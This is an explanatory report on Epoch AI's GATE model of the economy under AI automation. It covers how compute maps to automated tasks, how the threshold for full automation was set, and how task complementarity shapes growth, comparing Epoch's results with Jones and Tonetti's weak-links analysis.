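# Growth, compute and capability after full automation in Epoch AI's GATE model

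## What the GATE model is and how its output should be read

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a computer simulation of the world economy as artificial intelligence takes over human work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it on 21 March 2025 with a technical paper and an interactive web page called the playground, where anyone can change the assumptions and see new curves. "Endogenous" means that the simulation calculates investment and technical progress instead of taking them as assumptions. In the standard settings, AI eventually reaches full automation, meaning that it can do every economically useful task, whether or not it already does them all. The simulation continues past that point.

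In its launch post, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether AI will substantially speed up economic growth, how much investment it will attract and when, and how quickly automation will change labour markets. Ege Erdil started the project and built the first prototype. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), describes the model as an "integrated assessment model", a term best known from climate economics. Climate models of this kind simulate both the physics of warming and the economy that causes it and bears its costs. GATE similarly combines AI development with the economy. More computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more computing power. The link from computing power to automated work draws heavily on Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off.

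### One dollar through the three modules

At Epoch's default price, which is based on Nvidia's H100 chip at about $40,000, a dollar spent on AI chips at the start of 2025 buys the capacity for 10^18 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer) a year. About 30% of that capacity is lost each year as chips fail or go out of date, while better algorithms get more out of the chips that remain. GATE combines the two effects in its central quantity, effective compute, which is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for how much algorithms have improved since 2025. It is measured in eFLOP. In the default settings, algorithms start out improving by 70% a year, so after one year the effective compute from the original dollar is 0.7 × 1.7, or about 1.2 times what it was.

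The dollar could instead be spent on research. Hardware research makes only future chips cheaper per operation, while software research increases the effective compute from every chip, including those already installed. For both kinds, Epoch adapts the economist Charles Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth, in which progress comes from research spending and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Epoch also limits how far hardware and software can improve, and progress slows as they approach those limits. Buying chips quickly costs extra because factories and supply chains take time to expand, and these adjustment costs rise steeply with the pace of expansion. These are all parts of the first module, which turns money into effective compute.

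The second module converts effective compute into automated work. The economy can use effective compute to train AI systems or to run them. A larger training run increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Training uses compute only once, because a trained system can be copied without training it again, but running the copies uses compute every time. Epoch measures the running copies in digital workers. One digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one human worker.

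The price of a digital worker varies enormously from task to task. Epoch assumes that the easiest tasks require 10^15 eFLOP a year, a figure based on character recognition, an early success of automation. It assumes 10^24 for the hardest, which is 10 to 100 times an estimate of the human brain's computation. A dollar's worth of 2025 chips could therefore run a thousand digital workers on the easiest task. Once a sufficiently trained system existed, a single digital worker on the hardest task would need a million dollars' worth of those chips, if algorithms had not improved.

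The third module covers production. It combines human and digital work on all tasks into one quantity, effective labour. Effective labour, together with buildings and machines, produces gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. People consume part of GWP, and the rest goes into ordinary capital, chips and research, which starts the loop again.

### Labour, capital and what investment can increase

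How much a larger workforce adds to output depends on a formula that economists have used for about a century, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A × E^(1−α) × K^α

Y is GWP, E is effective labour and K is the stock of ordinary capital. A is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning how much output the economy gets from given inputs. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and Epoch sets it at 0.35. In the paper, T stands for both effective labour and the training compute that full automation requires, so this report uses E for the first and C_full for the second. The paper's formula also includes land or natural resources in fixed supply, but the default exponent on this input is zero, so it drops out.

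Two properties of the formula matter for everything that follows: diminishing returns to each input and constant returns to scale. Doubling capital while labour stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.35, a gain of only 27%, and doubling it again brings another 27% but requires twice as much added capital. Returns to labour diminish less sharply, with a doubling of labour alone raising output by 57%. Constant returns to scale means that doubling both inputs exactly doubles output.

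Long-run growth therefore depends heavily on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that investment can increase them. In an ordinary economy, capital is accumulable but labour is not. Each additional machine contributes less than the one before, until investment does little more than replace machines that wear out. If AI contributed nothing to GATE's economy, GWP would in the long run grow only as fast as the population, by 0.25% a year on the default setting, and output per person would stop growing.

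Real economies have avoided this because TFP has risen. GATE holds TFP constant, so none of its growth comes from better medicines, materials or management. Erdil and colleagues did this partly to keep the model simple and partly because its optimisation cannot handle unbounded consumption. If AI could raise TFP, many settings would produce growth that accelerates without limit. They acknowledge that the omission may make their estimates too low.

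GATE instead has digital workers. Money buys chips and chips run digital workers, so AI gradually turns labour into an input that can be accumulated, like capital. With constant returns to scale, diminishing returns no longer stop growth once investment can increase every important input. The economy can then settle into steady exponential growth, which economists call AK growth after the simplest model that has it.

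### Who decides, and how the computer finds the decision

Somebody in the model has to choose between consuming and investing. Epoch gives the job to a social planner, a single imagined decision-maker who chooses all investment in the world so as to maximise people's lifetime benefit from consumption. In symbols, the planner maximises

∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) dt

where c is consumption per head at time t and g is population growth. The discount rate β, 5% by default, makes later benefits count for less. After allowing for population growth, a benefit loses half its weight in about 15 years. The other parameter, η, is relative risk aversion, set at 1.45. It governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer: a further dollar is worth only 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. A planner with a high η sees little point in squeezing the people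 of today for the sake of much richer people later.

Erdil and colleagues take the 5% discount rate from surveys of the rates at which governments discount future consumption, but the formula uses it to discount the benefit people get from consumption. By the textbook rule, the rate for consumption equals the rate for benefit plus η times the growth rate of consumption. If consumption per head grows at 2% a year, a 5% rate for consumption corresponds to a rate of about 2% for benefit. The default planner is therefore rather less patient than the surveys imply, and a more patient one would have even more reason to invest early.

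Epoch chose a planner to avoid guessing how the markets for AI and chips will be organised. As a result, the model leaves out wages, prices, interest rates and rivalry between AI companies. By default, the planner also knows in advance how automation will unfold and can act on that knowledge from the first year. Simulated investment near the start may therefore look quite different from actual spending, as Epoch AI concedes in the model's documentation.

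No formula gives the planner's best plan, so a computer searches for it. In each one-year step, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training and running. The shares in each division must add up to one, which leaves five free numbers a year. The default simulation shows 80 years, but the search covers 160 to keep the model's artificial end date far from the years shown, so the plan consists of 800 numbers. The program starts with a guess, calculates the planner's objective, adjusts all the numbers in the direction that improves it, and repeats until the improvement is negligible or it reaches a limit on attempts. This method is called gradient descent, and a version of it is also used to train neural networks.

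### The optional add-ons

By default, the planner is well informed and captures the full social benefit of research, and workers change tasks without friction. Users can relax each assumption with an add-on.

The first add-on is a research wedge. A company that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit, because its rivals learn from it too, so companies spend less on research than would be best for everyone. To model this, the add-on divides the planner's perceived return on research by a constant, 8 by default. Epoch's paper and documentation differ slightly on what happens next. In the paper's appendix, Erdil and colleagues compute a plan from these understated returns and then run the economy on the true ones. According to the documentation, the wedge also lowers the true returns, which makes it a harsher test than the underlying economics justifies.

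The second is investor uncertainty, where the planner no longer knows that AI will one day be able to do every task and instead assigns probabilities to several possible ceilings. In Epoch AI's example, the planner puts a 50% chance on automation stopping at half of all tasks, 30% on it stopping at four fifths, and 20% on it reaching all of them. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the planner rules out the first ceiling and shifts its probability to the other two. The rule in the paper makes their probabilities 60% and 40%, while the documentation gives 55% and 45%. This uncertainty makes investment more cautious but doesn't change where automation ends, because the highest ceiling the planner considers is always the true one.

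The third add-on rules out labour reallocation, so every worker stays in one task permanently. By default, the model immediately moves people whose task AI has taken over to tasks that AI cannot yet do, which relieves the shortage of workers there. Epoch regards neither case as realistic and offers them as two extremes.

### Reading the results

Epoch AI calls GATE's curves conditional forecasts, meaning that they show what would follow if the equations and the chosen parameters were right. It does not present them as its own view of the future. Some of the model's assumptions are strong. It assumes that AI progress depends only on computing power and algorithms, so a shortage of training data never slows it. As Epoch AI points out in the launch post, the model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, though in practice much physical work would need robots.

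Epoch also trusts the model's broad patterns more than its numbers. It says the training compute needed for full automation is among the parameters that matter most, and the range it considers plausible spans eight orders of magnitude. A pattern that holds across that range, such as growth speeding up as automation advances, is therefore more informative than the date or growth rate in any single run. Epoch has even less confidence in the results for the years close to and after full automation, where it expects the model to predict poorly.

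Gradient descent may also settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and some extreme settings make the calculation unstable. The program runs two checks for these problems, one of which solves a much simpler version of the problem and gives a warning if the simple plan beats the full one. When a result looks strange, Epoch AI recommends that playground users change a parameter slightly. If the curves jump, the solver may be at fault, and the result shouldn't yet be read as a finding about the economics.

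Outsiders cannot easily go further than that. Anson Ho, a co-author of the paper, wrote in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that the code had so far been kept private or shared only with a small circle of collaborators. He described a model with more than forty parameters, solved by "some clunky variant of gradient descent", with add-ons that can make it especially unstable. Ho had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rebuild the playground from the paper and the web page. The copy ran, but world growth in it began at 5 to 6%, fell to 3% as automation advanced and recovered only near full automation. These rates were far below those in the official simulation. This was an early 2026 agent's first attempt, so the failure is weak evidence about the equations themselves. It does mean that the year-by-year path has to come from Epoch's own solver, though anyone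 can use a calculator to work out the growth rates that follow directly from the published formulas.

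## Full automation as a compute threshold

One of those formulas determines when full automation happens. Epoch orders every labour task in the economy by how much training an AI system needs before it can do the task. Full automation happens when training reaches the amount needed for the most demanding task, which is 10^36.5 eFLOP by default. The definition doesn't depend on AI companies' profits or the number of jobs lost.

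### From training compute to a share of tasks

The formula in the *GATE* paper has a flat part, a slope and a second flat part:

f = f₀, if C ≤ C_start

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start), if C_start < C ≤ C_full

f = 1, if C > C_full

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is that share at the start of the simulation. C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted for running time as the next subsection explains. C_start is the compute at which the share begins to rise, and C_full is the compute for full automation. The distance between them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is the FLOP gap, an idea from Davidson's takeoff report. Because the formula uses logarithms, every tenfold increase in compute between C_start and C_full adds the same number of percentage points to the share.

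Epoch sets the gap as a fraction of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and C_full. The largest run, which it took to be Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below 10^36.5. The default fraction of 0.55 makes the gap 5.9 orders of magnitude, so the share starts to rise near 10^30.6. From there each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. AI can do 30% of tasks at 10^31.9 and 50% at 10^33.2. The second half of the tasks takes far more compute than the first, because C at the 50% mark is only a two-thousandth of C_full.

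The "largest training run" in GATE is a single run that never stops, and the planner adds compute to it every year. Epoch AI concedes that this is clearly not how training works in practice, but argues that the error is small because training budgets have grown so fast that the newest compute makes up most of the total.

The model starts with some tasks already automated, because otherwise the chips already running AI would have no economic value. Epoch set this starting share at about 10% by matching the model's spending on computing to the world's, which it puts at 0.1% of output by the 2000s, rather than by counting real tasks. It found some support for the figure in the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

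Epoch says it has only weak evidence for the FLOP gap. Some forecasts expected substantial automation within a decade, and on the trend of the time, training runs would grow by about five orders of magnitude in a decade, to roughly 10^30.5. The paper also gives the fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another. Epoch's written definition measures the gap from the point where automation begins to rise, but the formula beside it measures from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks. Under the formula, the rise would begin near 10^29.8. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about C_full.

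### Running time as a substitute for training

A chess program with more time can search further ahead. A language model can likewise reason for longer, or produce many answers from which a checker picks the best. Extra compute at the running stage, which AI researchers call inference, can therefore make up for some missing training. The paper expresses this as

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the actual training run. The inference multiplier ι is the largest factor by which a task's running compute may exceed the minimum. The slope m is the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that replace one order of magnitude of training. By default ι is 10^5 and m is 2, so the allowance is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude. A training run counts as if it were about 316 times larger than it is.

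The actual runs behind each milestone are smaller by the same factor. These figures follow from the formula and the default settings:

| Share of tasks AI can do | C, including the inference allowance | Training run needed at maximum inference | Multiple of the largest run in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, about to rise | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 230 |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 10^29.4 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 | 100,000 |
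| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 | 200 million |

The allowance rests on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch, who argued that developers could trade two to six orders of magnitude of running compute for training compute, depending on the task. Epoch took the middle of that range and added one order of magnitude for "overtraining", the practice of training a model for longer than is efficient so that it takes less compute to run. Under Epoch's plausible ranges, the allowance could be worth anywhere from less than one order of magnitude of training compute to seven.

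Only tasks that need more training than the system has had require extra runtime compute. With m at 2, the multiplier is the square of the training shortfall, so a task that calls for ten times as much training as the system has had takes a hundred times the minimum runtime compute. Easier tasks take no more than before, so the planner loses nothing by setting the limit at its maximum.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a review that Epoch published, asked whether including inference compute makes any difference to the model. For the share of tasks AI can do, the multiplier is always at its maximum, so it has the same effect as dividing both thresholds by 316. Its separate contribution is the surcharge on running costs. The economist Ben Golub found this part under-explained. He noted that GATE makes hard tasks cheaper to run on larger models, whereas the price per token (the unit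 of text a language model processes) is generally highest for the largest models. Both can be true if a better-trained model solves a problem in far fewer steps. Golub guessed that this was the idea, but he wanted Epoch to set out the argument with numbers.

The allowance is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the FLOP gap. Epoch expected substantial automation once training runs reached about 10^30.5 FLOP, after a decade of growth. In the simulation, it takes a run of only 10^28.1. At the growth rate Epoch used, half an order of magnitude a year, substantial automation comes about five years earlier than that reasoning suggests.

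### Being able to do a task and doing it

The share f describes what AI could do if somebody paid for the compute. Suppose the training run has just reached 10^34, the threshold for full automation. It is still 2.5 orders of magnitude below the hardest task's training requirement, so one digital worker on that task would need 10^5 times the minimum of 10^24 eFLOP a year. The resulting 10^29 eFLOP a year is ten times Epoch's estimate of all the compute available for running AI worldwide at the start of 2025. GATE counts the task as automated even if the planner runs no AI on it.

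Epoch AI's documentation labels C_full "AGI training requirements", but people define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in several ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. "Most" could mean anything above half, and AI in GATE passes half at 10^33.2. Many other definitions cover only intellectual work, while Epoch's tasks include manual work. A company could therefore announce AGI, and be right by its own definition, long before the world reached full automation in GATE's sense. Epoch's standard is lower than OpenAI's in one respect, because AI only has to match a human worker on each task, not outperform one, however much computing that takes.

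The scale also stops at what people can do, because f cannot exceed 1. Greenblatt objected that Epoch's assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance.

### The origin of the threshold

Epoch took 10^36.5 from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain or over the course of evolution. For one comparison, Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Gemini Ultra's training used some 50 times as many and did not produce a system that could do every human job, so current methods evidently learn much less efficiently than brains do. How much less is uncertain. GATE's default implies a factor of about three trillion, and Epoch's plausible range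 for C_full, from 10^33 to 10^41, follows the spread of Cotra's estimates.

Cotra's estimate may not carry over exactly to GATE, for two reasons. Transformative AI usually means AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which might not require automating every task. Cotra also measured compute at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE uses the efficiency of 2025 algorithms, and Epoch mentions no conversion. At GATE's default rate of improvement, five years of better algorithms would lower the requirement by a factor of about 14. Both points suggest a lower threshold, though the second is small against a range of eight orders of magnitude.

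Epoch defends forecasting from compute partly with a historical example. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, that gap would close in about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive by around 2016. The method succeeded here, but the example covers only one ability and the computing power needed to run a system. C_full is the compute needed to train a system to do everything, and there is no comparable historical test for forecasts based on that.

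### Robots, new tasks and data

The most obvious problem with a threshold in training compute alone is manual work, which the model automates without robots. The *GATE* paper calls the difference between cognitive and manual tasks "particularly consequential", because AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world. Epoch left this distinction out because it would make the model slower to solve and because there are no good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks. Epoch has since studied robot supply separately. In an April 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière estimated plausible robot production rates from factory construction times and the supply of components, which are limits that more training compute would not remove.

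Users who doubt that AI will ever automate every task can set a ceiling, such as 80% of tasks. Epoch AI reports that the simulated path up to that point generally looks similar, provided the ceiling is high enough. But the simulation then never reaches full automation, so results for the years after full automation no longer apply.

GATE also assumes a fixed set of tasks. Historically, automation has been accompanied by new kinds of work, and some economists expect the same to happen with AI. Epoch acknowledges that it left this out, citing the computational difficulty and the model's limited focus on labour markets. Golub thought the omission highly relevant to any discussion of full automation and asked for a fuller account of how it affects the main predictions. If the new tasks take no more training than the hardest existing ones, AI can do them as soon as they appear and the threshold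 stays where it is. But one of Golub's examples, taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed, requires a human, so no training run would automate it.

The third omission is training data, and Epoch admits that leaving it out could make the timelines too optimistic. Villalobos and colleagues projected in 2022 that developers would exhaust the public supply of text, and Epoch expects the worst shortages in tasks that depend on physical experiments, where each observation is costly. If algorithms reach their default limit of 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025, the training run for full automation takes 10^30 actual operations, or 20,000 times Gemini Ultra's. By a common rule for language models, efficient training needs data in proportion to the square root of compute, so a rough estimate is that this run would need about 140 times as much data as Gemini Ultra's. Epoch replies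 that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms, but that claim describes a past in which data was plentiful. Epoch lists data as a priority for future versions of the model.

The time needed to move data between chips may also limit a training run of 10^30 FLOP. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph showed in 2024 that this can severely limit training somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The *GATE* paper cites this result among its limitations, but the automation formula has no term for it.

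### Training runs in late 2026

Developers passed GATE's starting value almost immediately. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and on current trends there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times GATE's starting value. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and larger runs may have taken place since without a public estimate. Published figures are often guesses from indirect evidence, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative.

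Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to be capable of more than twice that many a month by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 FLOP, three months of training would use a little over 10^27 FLOP at the first site and about 7 × 10^27 at the second. If algorithms have improved by 70% a year since the start of 2025, these runs would be worth roughly 4 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28 eFLOP. GATE's default share of tasks automated begins to rise at 1.1 × 10^28 eFLOP, so a single site could reach that level during 2027.

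Progress beyond that threshold may be slower, because training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but according to Epoch AI the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Raw compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements, according to the article. GATE uses one level of software efficiency worldwide, so it cannot represent a developer that has more chips but worse algorithms than its rivals.

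Restarting the simulation from late 2026 would require changing the FLOP gap fraction as well as the starting run. Epoch defines the gap as a fraction of the remaining distance, so replacing 5 × 10^25 with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 and leaving the fraction at 0.55 would move the start of the rise from 10^30.6 to 10^31.1. Faster progress in training would then, perversely, postpone automation. To keep the start at 10^30.6, the fraction would have to rise to 0.61.

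A more serious problem is that the formula is flat at lower levels of compute. With maximum inference, Grok 4 counts as 1.6 × 10^29, which is still in the flat part, so under the default parameters it can do 10% of tasks, the same as Gemini Ultra. Yet AI agents took on programming work in 2025 and 2026 that earlier systems could not do. Either of two changes within Epoch's own plausible ranges would raise Grok 4's share. Raising the FLOP gap fraction to 0.8 puts it at 24% of tasks without changing the compute needed for full automation. Lowering C_full to 10^33 puts it at 15% and cuts that compute by a factor of about 3,000. Early gains in automation are consistent with either change, so they cannot show on their own how much compute full automation requires.

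## Growth while some tasks still need people

In GATE, economic growth speeds up long before AI can do every task. The size of the increase depends on how well plentiful AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on the others. A building firm with free and unlimited software would gain something, but it would still need people to lay bricks.

### Combining tasks into effective labour

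Within a task, GATE simply adds people and digital workers together. Across tasks, it uses what economists call a constant-elasticity formula:

E = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

E is effective labour, T_i is the combined human and digital labour on task i, and the integral averages over all tasks. The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one task can replace another. If ρ were 1, only the total amount of labour would matter. Epoch allows only negative values, which make the tasks complements, so no amount of work on one can fully replace work on another. The default of −0.65 gives an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), of about 0.61. When one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, the economy uses only about 6% more of it relative to the other, so it spends a smaller share of its income on the cheaper task.

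If every task starts with the same amount of labour and AI multiplies the labour on half of them by ten, effective labour rises 2.1-fold. Multiplying the labour on those tasks by a thousand raises it 2.86-fold, and an infinite supply would raise it only 2.90-fold, because almost all the remaining scarcity is in the half that AI cannot do.

This is a version of the Baumol effect. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it always did, while musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity rises. Activities whose productivity is hard to raise take a growing share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

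### How much automation can add

The formula gives an upper limit on what partial automation can do for output with today's machines and buildings. Suppose AI does an unlimited amount of every task within its reach. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the integral and only the human share, 1 − f, is left. If the L workers in the economy move freely, they spread themselves over the remaining tasks, and each of these gets more labour than before:

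E = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

If they cannot move, the remaining tasks have only the workers they started with:

E = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

Output rises with the 0.65 power of effective labour. At the default settings it is therefore proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65) when workers move and to 1/(1 − f) when they stay. These are multiples of the level with no automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour, workers move | Effective labour, workers stay | Output, workers move | Output, workers stay |
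|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| 99% | 119,000 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 100 |

Every halving of the human share multiplies output by the same factor, 3.1 if workers move and 2 if they stay. Going from 90% to 95% automation therefore raises output by the same proportion as automating the first half of all tasks, and a steady pace of automation produces accelerating growth. If workers move, going from 30% to 35% automation raises output by 13%, while going from 85% to 90% raises it by 95%.

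The table understates the gains in one respect, because a richer economy would also build more machines. If capital eventually grew in proportion to output, output would rise by the full multiple in the effective-labour columns, which is 5.8 at 50% automation with mobile workers.

The gains are limited, however, as long as there are some tasks AI cannot do. If 5% of tasks always needed people, effective labour could never exceed about 2,000 times the human workforce, however many chips the planner bought. Growth might be very fast for a time, but it would eventually fall back to the rate of population growth.

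### Growth rates in Epoch's simulations

The full simulation has a limited supply of digital workers, a growing stock of capital and a planner who chooses how fast to automate. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the default run may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. At 30% a year, world output doubles in less than three years.

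Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, had not expected such large effects so long before full automation. They also do not take the figures literally, and call the default run's growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely.

They then tested whether more realistic obstacles would slow growth by switching on all three add-ons at once. They set the research wedge, which discourages research spending, at 10. The planner put a 50% chance on automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance on it reaching all of them, and workers could not change tasks. Growth at 40% automation was 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, but it was still explosive around full automation.

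This is weaker support for explosive growth than it seems, because two of the three obstacles fade as automation proceeds. Once automation passes 30% of tasks, the planner rules out the pessimistic ceiling, so by 40% doubt no longer discourages new spending. At any given pace of automation, keeping workers in their old tasks removes about two fifths of the growth that automation adds, but this stops mattering once AI can do the remaining tasks too. Potlogea and Ho also left ρ at its default in this run, so they did not combine immobile workers with stronger complementarity.

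### The evidence on ρ

Epoch took its default for ρ from a 2019 review of estimates for the United States by Michael Knoblach and colleagues. The review put the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, which corresponds to ρ between −1.22 and −0.15, and Epoch chose a value near the midpoint of that ρ range. However, the review's estimates measure how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole, while ρ in GATE represents how easily one task replaces another.

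The Stanford economists Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones, whose theory of research GATE adapts, explain why the difference matters in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). When wages rise, firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, and they can also automate more tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour reflect both responses, while the elasticity between tasks, σ, reflects only the first, so these estimates are an upper limit on σ. Several of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they choose 0.3 for tasks, equivalent to a ρ of −2.33.

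Jones later went lower. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published an essay by Jones that summer, reports one of the essay's illustrations: if AI replaced half of all economic inputs, by taking over all cognitive labour, GDP would rise by 19%. That result implies a σ of 0.2, or a ρ of −4. Both of Jones's values fall inside the range Epoch considers plausible, −5 to −0.2. Putting them into GATE's formulas, with capital fixed and automated tasks unlimited, gives much smaller output multiples:

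| ρ | Output at 50%, workers move | Output at 50%, workers stay | Output at 90%, workers move | Output at 90%, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (Epoch's default) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 45 | 10 |
| −2.33 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| −4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger complementarity typically did not prevent a large acceleration in growth, and the table helps to explain why. If workers can move freely, they shift to the tasks AI cannot do, so output rises substantially even when those tasks are very hard to replace. If workers cannot switch tasks, however, automating 90% of tasks less than doubles output at a ρ of −2.33. Real workers are somewhere between these extremes. A laid-off accountant, for example, is unlikely to be a good electrician straight away.

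### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links", after the saying about the strength of a chain. To show how much they matter, they suppose that some part of the economy becomes infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. If that part accounts for a share s of all spending, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

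This is the GATE formula for effective labour with immobile workers, written in different notation and applied to the whole economy instead of to labour alone. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.3, infinite software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third of GDP and find that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 18%.

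With Epoch's default elasticity, the same calculation for cognitive labour gives a gain of 87%. The result also depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over, and Jones and Tonetti leave them out of this exercise. If they are half the workforce and can do the remaining human tasks as well as anyone, labour on those tasks would double, and the gain would be about 48% even with σ at 0.3.

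Jones and Tonetti use computers as direct evidence. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. Computing became so cheap that the economy used far more of it while spending a smaller share of its income on it. This is what we would expect if tasks are complements, and it is evidence against any model in which tasks replace one another easily. But it cannot settle the dispute with Epoch, because spending shares fall in this way whenever σ is below 1, and Epoch's σ is 0.61.

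GATE may also understate how much a shortage of capital would limit output. Its production function combines effective labour and ordinary capital with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, even though the estimates behind ρ are for capital and labour and are all below 1. This is why the first table can show 45 times today's output from today's buildings and machines. If this elasticity were also 0.61, and capital started with 35% of income, output with mobile workers would reach 2.5 times its original level at 50% automation and 4.7 times at 90%. Without more capital, it could never exceed about five times its original level. Investment would gradually raise that limit, so the shortage would delay the gains without ruling them out.

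Epoch concedes part of the sceptics' case in the *GATE* paper, which says that AI and human labour probably complement or replace each other in much richer ways than one parameter can express, and that these may change over time. The paper also mentions laws that could keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judges and lawyers. Consumer demand is a further limit if people want goods that are hard to automate as well as goods that are easy to automate. Potlogea and Ho reply that a modeller can always add another bottleneck, and that one who keeps doing so may only be forcing the model to produce a more moderate result.

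### Weak links and the pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, in an economy where machines can take over research as well as production. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In their first scenario, AI continues this pattern, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Before 2060 it accelerates without limit, unless some essential tasks always need people.

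Jones has since updated these runs. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) shows growth of 13% in the faster scenario and concludes, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Jones and Epoch therefore agree that automating every task can produce explosive growth, but they disagree about the years before that. In an essay with the same title, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, whereas in GATE growth may exceed 20% while AI still cannot do 70% of tasks.

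The two percentages measure different things. Jones and Tonetti count every task that machines have taken over, including old ones such as threshing grain, and on that count the United States had automated 81% by 2023. GATE starts at about 10% because it covers mainly work that people still do. The two models are easier to compare by the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In Jones and Tonetti's data for 1950 to 2023, that fraction averages about 1.7%. For automation alone to produce 20% growth in GATE, with mobile workers and fixed capital, it would have to be about 11%.

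If automation continues at its historical pace, GATE's formula gives growth of less than 3% a year, even with Epoch's default for ρ. With automation at 11%, growth is almost 11%, even with Jones and Tonetti's much lower value of ρ. So as long as workers can move, the pace of automation affects growth more than the exact strength of the bottlenecks does.

The historical pace of automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks each industry had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic". If automation had been half as fast as this measurement indicates, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The first scenario depends on that estimate. They label the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

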